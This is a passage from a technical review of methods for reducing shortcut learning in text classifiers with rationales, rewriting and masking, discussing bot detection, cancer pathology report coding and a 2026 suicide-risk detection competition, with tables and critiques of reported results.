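Edited examples can also help. In a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, replacing 683 of 9,427 training examples with word-swap edits raised accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. Joshi and He also list earlier studies that disagree. One found no out-of-domain benefit for inference, another found that edited questions were worthwhile only if they cost much less to produce than new ones, and a third found that the two cost about the same. Rewriting can even introduce shortcuts. In the inference data, it tied the label more closely to negation words and to the number of words the two sentences share.

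For suicide-risk posts, partial editing could be dangerous. Suppose clinicians turn risk posts into harmless ones by removing explicit statements of intent, but leave in a remark about giving away a pet. The remark would then appear under both labels, and the classifier would learn to ignore a warning sign that the clinicians would have highlighted. To prevent this, they would have to change every warning sign in the post, or write several versions that each change different ones.

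Looser rewriting also adds variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write new reviews that resemble the originals but may differ in many places. Adding these to the training data improved sentiment classification both in-domain and out-of-domain, and in some settings they were more useful than the versions written by people. However, larger changes can also alter features unrelated to the label, which makes it less clear what the classifier learns from each pair.

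### Changing the cue and keeping the label

Rewriting can also do the reverse, changing a suspected cue while keeping the label the same. In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, presented at AAAI in 2026, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) used this method to correct detectors of social bots, which are automated accounts that pose as people. They chose the cues themselves, without expert rationales, and had a language model do the rewriting.

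They tested four cues in the text of the posts: sentiment (positive or negative), emotion (such as optimism or joy), topic (daily life, or sports and pop culture) and human values (such as achievement or conformity). They created the shortcuts by selecting which accounts to train on, without inserting anything into the posts. For sentiment, for example, all the bots in the training set wrote positive posts and all the humans wrote negative ones. A reversed test set had negative bots and positive humans, and in a balanced test set sentiment was unrelated to the label.

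DeepSeek, a large language model, then rewrote the training posts to change the cue. "Having a hard time with heaps & priority queues" became "Having a great time with heaps & priority queues". Zheng and colleagues used the rewrites in three ways:

- They mixed original and rewritten posts within each account, so that its posts leaned as little as possible towards either value of the cue.
- They used original posts for about half of the accounts in each class and rewritten posts for the rest.
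- They trained RoBERTa on more than 200,000 pairs of original and rewritten posts to represent both members of a pair in a similar way.

The last of these worked best overall. The table shows its results for a detector that classifies RoBERTa's representations of the posts, averaged over the study's three datasets. "Clean" means the training data didn't contain the shortcut, "Shortcut" means it did, and "Corrected" means it did but RoBERTa had received the extra training.

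| Cue | Reversed test: clean | Shortcut | Corrected | Balanced test: clean | Shortcut | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 83.7% | 30.1% | 65.6% | 84.7% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| Emotion | 87.6% | 50.5% | 65.0% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 77.4% |
| Topic | 84.7% | 56.4% | 77.2% | 84.7% | 75.1% | 81.8% |
| Values | 83.2% | 45.1% | 64.4% | 83.4% | 71.1% | 76.5% |

Averaged over the four cues, accuracy on the reversed tests fell from 84.8% to 45.5%, then rose to 68.1% after the correction. On the balanced tests, which are closer to the data a detector might process on a new platform, it fell from 84.9% to 71.0%, then rose to 78.3%. The correction recovered a little over half of the loss on both sets of tests.

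The study's headline figures are relative changes. The reported drop of 32% is an average over the reversed and balanced tests, for this detector and another that also uses the network of connections between accounts. The reported recovery of 56% is due in large part to cases where accuracy started near zero. With the sentiment cue in one dataset, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 41.5%, a relative improvement of 715% but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

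Rewriting also complicates the labels. A human's post is partly machine-written after DeepSeek rewrites it, and the detector's task is closely related to deciding whether a machine wrote a post. Zheng and colleagues show that the rewrites stay close to the originals in wording and meaning, but this does not establish that the signs of a human author survive.

This problem is harder in risk monitoring, because making a despairing post cheerful would often remove a reason for the label along with the cue. Expert rationales could help by marking the phrases the rewriting must preserve.

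### Finding words that act as cues

Zheng and colleagues knew which cues to change because they had created them. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, looked for suspicious words using the model's own word representations. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar lists are neighbours. Before RoBERTa is trained on a classification task, the neighbours of "movie" include "film" and "music".

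Chew and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon reviews selected so that "movie" occurred only in negative reviews and "book" only in positive ones. After training, the words closest to "movie" in the classifier's representation space included "disappointing" and "flawed", while those closest to "book" included "perfect" and "remarkable". The classifier treated the two neutral nouns much like negative and positive words. It scored 95.7% on test reviews with the same pattern, but 53.3% on reviews that contained either noun without the pattern.

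Real data produced similar shifts. In a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, "gay" and "black" moved towards insults, which may be how the identity-term shortcut looks inside a model. "Canada" also moved towards them, because 94% of the comments that mentioned it were toxic.

To detect such words automatically, Chew and colleagues scored each word by how much the sentiment or toxicity of its neighbours changed during training. Human judges agreed that five or six of the ten highest-scoring words in each dataset were false cues, as were 40% to 53% of the top 50. The judges' standard is open to question, since the cues they confirmed for film reviews include "not" and "problem", which can both be reasons for a negative label. Developers could use the list to decide which words to mask or balance in the training texts, but someone who knows the task would have to check it first.

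If the model can be retrained, the text need not change. Chew and colleagues added a penalty on changes to RoBERTa's parameters, which keeps words close to their original meanings. Accuracy on reviews without the false pattern rose from 53.3% to 91.3%. Freezing the parameters and training only a small set of additional inputs gave 92.9%, compared with 95.6% for a model trained on reviews without the false pattern. Neither method needs rationales or a list of cues, but both assume that the model did not already learn the same association in pretraining, which is doubtful for the names of groups that people often insult.

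### Keeping only the relevant part

Rationales can be used to remove a cue without identifying it, by keeping what the annotators marked and blanking out the rest. Dembinsky and colleagues compared this masking with attribution penalties in their image experiments, where the planted cues were patches, backgrounds and tints. Each image shows an item of clothing on top of a photograph. The task is to name the item, and its outline serves as the rationale.

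They call the masking method "Sufficiency", but it is a way of training and should not be confused with the measure of that name, so "rationale-only training" is a clearer term. The model still sees the full pictures as well:

total loss = classification loss on the full picture + λ × classification loss on the item alone

When the cue was assigned at random in the test pictures, rationale-only training raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for penalties on attributions. A penalty can change the explanation while leaving the cue available in every training picture. Masking removes the cue, so the model can lower its loss only by learning something about the item.

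Dembinsky and colleagues found further support for this account by testing the trained models on pictures with only the item and pictures with only the cue. After rationale-only training, the models were generally more accurate on the item-only pictures and relied less on the cue in the cue-only pictures, most clearly for patches and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. The size of the gain is less certain. For the main results, they chose λ by accuracy on the same test pictures with random cues, which somewhat favours every method. They also did not try masking randomly chosen regions, so some of the benefit could come from training on altered pictures in general.

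The method helped much less with the tint, because masking works only when the cue and the reasons are in different places. If the whole picture is reddish, cutting away the background leaves a reddish item whose colour still predicts the label.

In text, a hashtag is like the coloured patch, because keeping only the highlighted words removes it unless an annotator highlighted it. Style is more like the tint. Suppose most of the risk posts in a training set come from a forum where people write in lower case with many abbreviations, while the other posts come from a site where people write more formally. A clinician highlights "gave my dog away bc i wont need him". Masking everything else leaves the lower case, the abbreviation and the missing apostrophe in place, so the classifier can still distinguish the two sources. More careful highlighting would not help, because the style is in the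 words that should be highlighted.

Rewriting is better suited to stylistic cues. An editor can turn the sentence into "I gave my dog away because I won't need him", which keeps the reason and the label but changes the style. An editor can also write a harmless post in the forum's style, such as "gave my dog a bath bc he stank", so that the style appears under both labels. Both methods require someone to decide what counts as a reason, which in cases like this is a clinical judgement.

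## Cancer pathology reports: whether expert rationales are worth their cost

Experts could label more texts in the time they spend marking rationales for their labels. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared what a classifier gains from each. They used pathology reports, in which a pathologist describes tissue seen under a microscope. The classifier had to choose the primary cancer site, the part of the body where the cancer began, from a list of 69.

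### Reasons recorded during a quality check

The 128,649 reports came from the New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah cancer registries in SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's cancer statistics programme. Certified tumour registrars, who code cancer records professionally, had labelled every report.

The rationales were a by-product of checking a program that codes some incoming reports automatically. Specialists review about 10% of the reports it codes. A specialist who disagrees with the program's diagnosis enters the correct one and highlights the words that support it. The registries' manual, SEER's *Annotation Tasks* (2020), describes several versions of the procedure. In one, highlighting is optional when the registrar and the program agree. When they disagree, a second registrar, usually a senior one, resolves the disagreement and can add or remove highlights.

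This produced 99,125 usable highlight rationales in 89,718 reports. The rationales average 14 words, in reports that average almost 580, and about one in six is only one or two words long. Most of the rationales probably come from reports that the earlier program had coded wrongly, a bias that Metzner and colleagues acknowledge.

### Phrases as extra training texts

Metzner and colleagues gave each rationale the label of its report and added it to the training set as a separate text. For example, a 600-word report labelled "colon" might yield a second text, also labelled "colon", that reads only "adenocarcinoma of the sigmoid colon". At test time the classifier received whole reports without highlights. This training method is close to the rationale-only training that Dembinsky and colleagues tried on images.

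The classifier was Clinical Longformer, an existing transformer pretrained on medical text that accepts long documents. Metzner and colleagues used it with and without an extra layer that computes attention over words and phrases. As a control, they trained both versions on 96,679 additional labelled reports, which matched the training rationales in number and mix of cancer sites.

| Added to 87,252 reports | Plain: accuracy | Plain: macro F1 | Phrase attention: accuracy | Phrase attention: macro F1 |
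|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| 94,176 rationales, sufficiency above 0.2 | 89.0% | 0.586 | 90.4% | 0.620 |
| 80,950 rationales, sufficiency above 0.817 | 88.8% | 0.580 | 90.4% | 0.610 |
| 96,679 more reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

Adding more reports gave the best score in every column, so Metzner and colleagues recommend that anyone who mainly wants accuracy label new reports rather than annotate rationales in reports that already have labels.

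The case for rationales is strong for the plain model. But with phrase attention, rationales achieved half of the accuracy gain and about 70% of the macro F1 gain, and the remaining gap of 0.8 points in macro F1 is less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. Those intervals match the formula for a simple proportion of the 22,012 test reports, which leaves out the uncertainty that rare sites add to macro F1. In the experiments with fewer rationales described below, the F1 score for thyroid cancer varied between 0.04 and 0.38 with phrase attention, enough to move macro F1 by half a point.

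The control reports may have had an advantage besides their length. New Jersey supplied 83% of the original training reports but only 49% of the test reports. Metzner and colleagues matched the control reports to the rationales by cancer site, but they don't report how many came from each registry. If the control reports came from the general pool, as the test set did, they would have included many more reports from Louisiana and Utah, which could explain part of their benefit.

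Metzner and colleagues chose to add rationales as separate training texts after trying two other methods. Training the model to predict which words belong to the rationale lowered macro F1 from 0.547 to 0.525. Adding an attention layer restricted to the highlighted words raised it to 0.573, above the 0.562 the plain model reached with rationales as extra texts. They describe extra texts as the best of the three methods, but this is true only for the model with phrase attention. Without a version of the added layer that ignores the rationales, it is hard to tell whether the highlights or the layer itself helped.

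### A few rationales did not help reliably

The experiments on scarce data used all 87,252 reports but only 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common sites. With phrase attention, overall macro F1 fell by 0.7 to 1.4 points in every case. In the plain model, it fell by 1.2 points with 100 rationales per site, but rose by 0.1 points with 500 and 0.3 points with 1,000.

F1 scores for individual cancer sites followed no clear pattern as rationales were added. In the plain model, the score for kidney cancer was 0.521 without rationales, 0.522 with 100, 0.554 with 500 and 0.432 with 1,000. The score for thyroid cancer was zero without rationales despite 1,500 training reports, and the paper doesn't explain why.

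Metzner and colleagues suggest that a small batch of fragments acts as noise because fragments look so different from whole reports. The experiment is weak evidence about the film-review studies, which had only a few hundred labelled texts in total. It also had no control with a few thousand extra reports, so the advice to label more reports is based on a comparison at one very large size.

### What the same budget would buy

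The study gives no hours or prices, but its equal counts let us work out how cheap a rationale would have to be. On the 22,012 test reports, the accuracy gains equal these numbers of extra correct answers:

| | Plain | Phrase attention |
|---|---|---|
| From 96,679 rationales | 66 | 88 |
| From 96,679 more reports | 396 | 176 |
| Rationale gain divided by report gain | 0.17 | 0.50 |

If gains grew in proportion to the number of rationales or labelled reports added, a rationale would be the better purchase for the plain model when it cost less than 17% as much as a new labelled report. With phrase attention, the threshold would be 50%.

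If coding a new report takes a registrar four minutes and highlighting the reason at the same time takes one minute more, all the rationales would take 1,611 hours, which is enough time to code 24,170 new reports. With phrase attention, the rationales would add 88 correct answers, compared with 44 from the new reports. In the plain model, the rationales would add 66, compared with 99 from the new reports.

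If the registrar has to reopen and reread an old report, a highlight might also take four minutes, and labelling new reports would clearly be the better use of that time for both models. Metzner and colleagues agree with Zaidan and colleagues that annotators should record the label and the reason together. Crowd workers in ER-Test took 78% as long to highlight a review as to label one, and that ratio would also favour labelling new reports here.

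These calculations favor rationales because the first few thousand extra reports usually help more than later ones, while small numbers of rationales did not reliably help. The accuracy gains from rationales were also within the margin of error for both models.

Labels are unusually easy to get in this field. *Deep active learning for classifying cancer pathology reports* explains that SEER collects hundreds of thousands of reports a year, which experts code as part of cancer surveillance. A developer can therefore add labelled reports without commissioning annotation. Nobody routinely assigns a risk level to every post on a social network, so the same comparison could have a different result there.

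### Choosing the "sufficient" rationales

Metzner and colleagues also tested whether a subset of better rationales would help more. They scored each one with the version of sufficiency in which higher is better:

score = 1 − max(0, p(full report) − p(rationale alone))

Both probabilities are for the site that the model predicts from the full report. If the model gives "breast" a probability of 0.95 on the full report and 0.70 on the highlighted phrase, the score is 0.75. That rationale passes a threshold of 0.2 but not one of 0.817. The researchers chose the higher threshold because it removed about 88% of the rationales that had led to wrong predictions in preliminary experiments.

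Selecting rationales did not consistently help. The threshold of 0.2 removed under 3% of the rationales and raised macro F1 by 1.5 points in the plain model, but by only 0.3 with phrase attention. It was the best of several thresholds tested, and there was no comparison with removing the same number of rationales at random. With phrase attention, the stricter threshold lowered macro F1 from 0.617 to 0.610.

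The formula can cause the filter to discard good rationales. Suppose the model wrongly predicts "lung" with a probability of 0.95 on the full report, but from the specialist's phrase alone it correctly predicts "breast" and gives "lung" only 0.05. The phrase scores 0.10, so the filter removes it even though it could have corrected the error. If the model gives its prediction a probability of only 0.30 on the full report, even a useless phrase scores at least 0.70.

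The score also depends on how common the cancer site is. The stricter threshold kept 95% of the rationales for breast cancer, by far the most common site, but 70% of those for pancreatic cancer. Metzner and colleagues think the model's greater confidence on common sites is a more likely cause than better highlighting.

### Sufficiency and two kinds of learning

Kamp and colleagues asked more directly whether sufficiency predicts what a model can learn from a rationale. They created 14 task versions from six datasets, which covered argument detection, sentiment, hate speech, inference and two grammatical or name-finding tasks. They trained four small models of similar size three times each: BERT, the newer ModernBERT, and Pythia and GPT-Neo, which read from left to right.

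They measured two abilities as ratios:

recognition = token F1 of a model trained to find rationale words / token F1 of giving every word the more common label

gain = F1 with attention regularisation / F1 without it

A ratio above 1 is an improvement. The table shows how many task versions had an average gain above 1 with attention regularisation, and in how many of those the whole confidence interval was also above 1.

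| Model | Average gain | Consistent gain |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

Only ten of the 56 combinations showed a consistent gain, and each had only three runs, so even their intervals may be unreliable. The largest gain for BERT was in recognising arguments on topics absent from training, where F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics it rose by about 1%. ModernBERT's score rose by 22% on one version of HateXplain, but it started at 0.50 and still finished below ordinary BERT's 0.66. Kamp and colleagues did not try random words as a target, so some of these gains may not depend on what the annotators marked.

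Sufficiency predicted neither ability well. Across the datasets, BERT tended to gain more where the rationale alone was nearly enough to classify the text, but the correlation of −0.49 was far from significant with six data points. Recognition showed no relation to sufficiency. The ratio used to measure recognition is insensitive, though, because in a task where rationales cover 1% of the words, a model that marks no words scores above 0.97, which leaves almost no room to improve.

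When Kamp and colleagues compared individual texts, models were more often right where the rationale alone was not enough, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This is partly arithmetic, because the study computes sufficiency for the correct label. That label's probability can fall by more than 0.5 when the model sees only the rationale only if it was above 0.5 on the full text, and in a two-class task the ordinary model's prediction is then always correct. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence about rationales than it appears, though it supports their proposal to read sufficiency as a measure of what the context contributes.

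### Why an informative phrase may not improve the classifier

Marking a phrase as a rationale can add nothing to training, even when the phrase is decisive to a reader, because the model may already rely on it. Suppose the model assigns "breast" a probability of 0.97 when given the whole report, and the same probability when given only "invasive ductal carcinoma of the left breast". The phrase then has perfect sufficiency, and there is no error to correct.

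Other reports are hard to classify because of the text around the diagnosis. A patient with a new colon tumour may have had breast cancer ten years earlier, and the medical history may mention the breast repeatedly. The line "adenocarcinoma, sigmoid colon" is enough on its own to determine the label, but the classifier has to find it among 600 words and discount the history. It cannot learn to do this from the isolated line.

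Even a rationale that works as intended can lower a model's in-domain score if it makes the model rely less on a shortcut that still works on in-domain data.

### Buying rationales to look for shortcuts

The pathology study used only in-domain tests, so it could not show whether rationales weaken a shortcut. Reports contain details about the institution as well as the patient. Suppose a clinic that treats mostly breast cancer prints its name at the top of every report. Another thousand labelled reports from that clinic would strengthen the link between the name and "breast", and accuracy on test reports from the same registries might rise. The highlighted phrases leave the name out, but any benefit would appear only on reports from elsewhere or on reports with the name changed.

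One result suggests that the models did not depend much on the experts' reasons. Metzner and colleagues trained the models on reports with every occurrence of the highlighted phrases deleted. The plain model's accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 88.5% when trained on full reports, and the model with phrase attention reached 90.0% in both cases. Training on the phrases alone gave 80.1% for the plain model and 78.0% for the model with phrase attention.

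The rationales may simply be incomplete, since a report often states the site several times in different words. The models may also have used artefacts, a possibility that Metzner and colleagues mention but did not investigate. Registrars could help to distinguish these explanations by trying to code a sample of the reports with the rationales removed. If they can still name the site, the remaining text contains legitimate evidence for it. If only the classifier can name it, its attributions for those reports are a good place to look for artefacts.

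Such a search needs far fewer rationales than training does. At one minute each, highlights for 500 reports take a little over eight hours. The sample should include reports that the classifier codes correctly, most of which get no highlights in the registries' quality check. In the clinic example, the program would usually be right about "breast", so the specialist would agree and would not have to mark a reason.

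Finding faults can also help developers decide which labels to buy. *Global Explainability of A Deep Abstaining Classifier for Cancer Pathology Reports*, a 2026 paper, used explanations of a classifier that can decline to answer to trace errors in identifying tumour type. The causes included mislabelled reports, missing information and conflicting evidence, and the paper suggested focused annotation as one remedy. Labelling extra reports at random would not have revealed those causes.

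## Suicide-risk posts: asking systems for the evidence as well as the risk level

The cancer registries collected highlights as a by-product of checking codes. Someone who has to respond to a post about suicide needs to see the evidence for a risk level, because the level alone doesn't tell them what the writer said. Kshirsagar, Morris and Bowman argued in *Detecting and Explaining Crisis* (2017) that detecting a crisis without explaining it is of limited use. A 2026 competition applied that idea by scoring systems on the evidence they returned as well as the level they chose.

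### What the 2026 Cup asked for

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup*, announced a task based on posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum. Entrants received 1,635 labelled posts by 153 people, and the public leaderboard used another 378 posts by 36 people. For each post, a system returns one of four risk levels, the phrases that support it, and any of 24 psychological factors that apply.

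The levels follow the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument. The table takes its definitions from *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (Feng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) and its counts from *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026). The system in the second paper ranked third of 53 on the public leaderboard.

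| Level | Definition | Posts | Posts with marked phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | No explicit mention of suicide | 611 | 23 |
| Ideation | Explicit suicidal expression without a plan | 519 | 519 |
| Behavior | Suicidal expression with a plan or self-harm | 391 | 391 |
| Attempt | A recent or past suicide attempt | 114 | 114 |

Nineteen of the 24 factors raise risk, and the other five are protective. Hopelessness applies to 745 posts, the protective factor "coping strategy" to 443, and the rarest factor to eight.

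The entrants report this formula for the overall score:

score = 0.4 × risk F1 + 0.3 × phrase F1 + 0.3 × factor F1

Risk F1 is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the four levels in proportion to how common each level is. Factor F1 is a macro F1, so the factor with eight posts counts as much as the one with 745.

Phrase F1 counts a predicted phrase as matching an annotated phrase if either contains the other and the prediction is at most three times as long. Each annotated phrase can match only once. For example, if the annotators marked "thinking about suicide" and "can't see a future", and a system returns only "I keep thinking about suicide", the prediction matches the first phrase because it contains that phrase and has five words to its three. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the post scores 0.67. A post scores 1 if the annotators marked nothing and the system returns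 nothing. The final figure is the average over all posts.

### Better labels or better evidence

The organisers originally announced a different formula, which gave 60% of the score to the risk level, measured by macro F1, and 20% each to the factors and phrases. The table applies both sets of weights to two invented systems, assuming for simplicity that their component scores stay the same.

| System | Risk F1 | Phrase F1 | Factor F1 | Score reported by entrants | Announced weights |
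|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better labels | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.758 | 0.792 |
| Better evidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.764 | 0.776 |

The system with better evidence wins by 0.006 under the entrants' formula but loses under the announced one. That margin is close to the gap between second and fourth place on the public leaderboard, so the choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of model.

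The change from macro to weighted F1 also made the most serious level count for less. Attempt posts make up 7% of the labelled data. The F1 score for that level contributes at most 0.028 to the entrants' formula, whereas it could have contributed 0.15 under the announced one. (A later section discusses what different kinds of error cost.)

### Who marked the posts

The data comes from an earlier project by the same team. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* that three "well-trained researchers in Psychology and Computer Science" annotated the posts and resolved disagreements through discussion.

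Other sources describe the annotators' qualifications differently. The Cup's announcement calls them trained researchers, and Feng and colleagues call them trained annotators. IEEE Big Data's overview of the competitions advertises the data as "expert-labeled". Shelat and colleagues repeatedly call the annotators clinicians, which the original description does not support. Researchers in psychology may well have relevant expertise, but that description does not mention any of the three having assessed patients. The Cup's phrases are therefore better evidence of what trained researchers consider a reason than of what clinicians consider one.

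The annotators agreed well on labels. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.84 for the risk levels and 0.79 for the factors. The announcement repeats those figures but gives no agreement figure for the phrases, so it is hard to say what phrase F1 a careful human would achieve.

As a partial check on consistency, Shelat and colleagues compared the annotations in 163 pairs of posts that shared more than 90% of their words. In 6.7% of the pairs, or about 11, the two posts had different risk levels. Some of those differences may be correct, because changing one word can turn a thought into a plan. The annotations for the factors matched in 98.7% of cases, but two posts picked at random would match in about 82% of cases, because most factors are absent from most posts.

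### Good phrases from a system that ignores them

The annotators chose the risk level first and then marked the words that supported it. Systems can also work in this order, but the phrases they select may then be unrelated to how they chose the level.

Suppose a post reads "I keep thinking about suicide and nothing helps #latenight". One part of a system chooses the risk level Ideation because of the hashtag. Another part, trained on the annotators' phrases, returns "thinking about suicide" as evidence. The phrase matches the annotators' choice, so the system gets full marks for both level and evidence. Deleting the hashtag makes the first part switch to Indicator, but phrase F1 on the original post doesn't measure this dependence on the hashtag.

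Shelat and colleagues' system similarly separates predicting the risk level from finding the supporting phrases. Several models together first predict a level from the whole post. Seven taggers then receive the post and that level, and classify each word as inside or outside a supporting phrase. The system keeps a phrase if at least two taggers propose it, and deletes all phrases if the final level is Indicator. The phrases can affect the level only through three handwritten rules, which can raise it. These rules changed the level of eight posts in the labelled data, correcting seven and introducing one error.

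The system's phrase F1 of 0.7953 is good evidence that its taggers learned what the annotators tended to mark, but almost no evidence of what the first group of models relied on. Li, Li and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, acknowledge this limit in their own system, which came ninth. It copies every phrase exactly from the post, so it can't invent a quotation, but the part that chooses the risk level can still read the rest of the post. They claim only that the phrases are in the text, not that the phrases caused the prediction. In the terms used for explanations generally, phrase F1 measures plausibility.

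A model can also name concepts that its decision doesn't depend on. Shelat and colleagues tried a model with an intermediate layer of clinical concepts to help it predict the risk level. Its risk F1 was 0.7358, and 0.7403 when they set every concept to zero. The model had another path from the text to the level and evidently didn't need the concepts. A reviewer who saw "hopelessness: high" beside the prediction would have had no reason to suspect that the concept made so little difference.

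Deleting the returned phrases and running the risk model again would be a more direct test, though it has the problems with incomplete rationales and unnatural text described earlier. Neither Shelat and colleagues nor Li, Li and Gao report doing this. Another option is to give the risk model only the phrases. The risk model then couldn't use the hashtag, but the part that selects the phrases still could. In this dataset, returning no phrases almost always means Indicator, so the selector could pass on a decision based on the hashtag through whether it returns any phrases.

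### Could a keyword list score well?

Annotators leave hashtags unmarked, but they are supposed to mark suicide-related words, so a system's reliance on those words is harder to detect by comparing its evidence with theirs. The organisers define evidence as expressions that directly or indirectly signal suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so a system that reacts to the word "suicide" wherever it appears may agree with the annotators on many posts. Similarly, a hate speech classifier that reacts to "moslems" agrees with the crowd workers who highlighted that word.

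The scoring helps such a system in two ways. A system that returned no phrases for any post would have a phrase F1 of 0.36 on the labelled data, because 588 of the 1,635 posts have no marked phrases. Also, according to Shelat and colleagues' account of the matching rule, a prediction can count as a full match even if it is much shorter than the annotator's phrase. For example, the single word "suicide" would fully match "thinking about suicide again".

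Suppose a list of words appears in 90% of the 1,024 posts above the lowest level and in 15% of the 588 posts without evidence. The system returns the words around each match, and these excerpts score 0.60 on average in the posts above the lowest level. We count the 23 exceptional Indicator posts as zero.

phrase F1 = (588 × 0.85 + 1,024 × 0.90 × 0.60) / 1,635 = 0.64

Nearly half of that score comes from posts where the system correctly returned nothing. The figures are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse.

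Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Prediction*, come closest to building this. They generate candidate phrases around suicide-related keywords, use DeBERTa to judge each candidate, and return nothing for posts with the risk level Indicator. Their phrase score was 0.7605. This score doesn't show how well the keywords would do by themselves, because DeBERTa also reads the surrounding words and can reject a phrase such as "my essay about suicide".

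The result may also be slightly too high. Hu and colleagues removed the 23 Indicator posts with marked phrases before testing. Their system returns no phrases when it chooses Indicator, so it scores zero on any such post it classifies correctly. Including these posts in proportion could lower the result by up to about one point. They also split the data for this test by post, so posts by one person could be in both the training and test sets. Shelat and colleagues split by author because people often repeat themselves. They found that if an author's other posts show one of the rarest factors, the odds that a given post shows it are about six times higher.

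Li, Li and Gao also use keywords to propose candidate phrases, along with sentence boundaries and suggestions from another model. A second step decides which candidates to keep and limits how many phrases each risk level can have. This step raised phrase F1 from 0.7488 to 0.7609, mainly by reducing the average number of phrases returned per post from 1.35 to 1.01. Precision rose and recall fell. Nearly all the gain came from one of the two groups of post authors they tested on.

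None of these three teams reports the score of a keyword list alone, so their papers don't settle whether one could win the Cup, but they give reason to doubt that a crude one could. A list that perfectly separated Indicator posts from the rest and labeled everything else Ideation would have a risk F1 of only 0.59, because it would mislabel every Behavior and Attempt post. The entrants' systems scored above 0.80.

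More specific lists also make mistakes. One of Shelat and colleagues' rules looks for words describing a completed act. When applied to whole posts, it was right in 28% of the posts containing those words. Restricting it to the phrases their taggers had marked raised its precision to 67%. This is one of the few results in the Cup papers where evidence made the risk level more reliable, but it concerns a handful of posts and raised overall risk F1 by only 0.0018. Two other rules got worse under the same restriction because they depended on context outside the marked phrases.

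It is also unclear whether the keyword is a shortcut. Feng and colleagues describe Indicator, the lowest risk level, as a post that does not explicitly mention suicide, so by their definition an explicit mention is a reason for a higher level. Shelat and colleagues instead describe the lowest level as a post that concerns suicide but shows no risk to the writer. A post like "my cousin's school had a talk about suicide today" fits the second definition but not the first.

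In the opposite case, someone writes "gave my dog to my sister, she'll take better care of him" without mentioning suicide. A clinician might find this worrying, but under the first definition it is an Indicator post, and such posts almost never have marked phrases. A classifier trained on this data could learn to treat only explicit statements as evidence, and marking nothing in a post like this would improve its phrase F1.

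A useful test would include many posts of both kinds, labeled by people who had read the surrounding context, and would compare the entrants' models with a plain word list. If the models beat the word list on the Cup's own posts but not on these, their advantage would probably depend on how people on this forum write about suicide.

### Definitions help where they exist

The factors in the Cup have written definitions. When Shelat and colleagues gave a model each definition and asked whether it fitted the post, factor F1 rose from 0.3795 to 0.6172. A similar approach failed for phrases. A model that searched for passages matching a description of evidence scored 0.4830, while an ordinary tagger trained on the annotators' markings scored 0.7787.

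They attribute this to the codebook, which defines hopelessness but does not say which words justify a risk level. They could therefore only instruct the model to find whatever supports the label, which presumably gave it no new information. An ordinary tagger can instead learn the annotators' habits, such as how much of a sentence they mark and whether they mark a repeated statement both times. Some of these habits reflect clinical reasons, and others may be conventions of three people working together.

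A rationale for one label also may not help with another. Shelat and colleagues trained a model to predict the factors from the annotators' risk phrases alone, and it scored 0.1897, compared with 0.1900 for a model trained on random text of the same length from the same posts. Phrases that show someone is thinking about suicide seldom contain information about whether they have lost a job or have a supportive family. Checking a factor prediction takes a separate rationale for that factor, which the Cup did not require.

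### Two datasets from licensed professionals

Two dataset papers describe their annotators' clinical credentials more clearly. For *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025), clinical psychologists and other licensed professionals marked signs of depression. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) provides labels for several kinds of crisis.

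| Dataset | Posts | Annotators | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Cup | 1,635 | Three researchers in psychology and computer science | Risk level, supporting phrases, 24 factors |
| Bolegave and Bhattacharya | 1,017 | Clinical psychologists and other licensed professionals | Phrases showing depression, 12 symptoms |
| Byun and colleagues | 1,020 | Two licensed psychologists, a postdoctoral clinical resident and a licensed social worker | Seven types of crisis, each ongoing or past |

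Bolegave and Bhattacharya gave their annotators more guidance on choosing phrases than the Cup's codebook seems to contain. A phrase should express or strongly imply a symptom, include the context needed to understand it, and otherwise be as short as possible. The symptoms come from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Their published example lists the phrases and symptoms separately, so a reader can see that the post shows low mood and feelings of worthlessness, but not which phrase the professional took as evidence of each symptom.

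They used the dataset to rate explanations by three language models from 2025. The models received either instructions alone or instructions with some invented examples. Span recall is the share of the experts' phrases that appear in an explanation. Symptom F1 measures how closely the explanation's symptoms match the experts'. GPT-4.1 also rated coherence from 1 to 5, using another prompt.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence | Combined |
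|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.93 | 0.700 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.99 | 0.707 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.94 | 0.671 |
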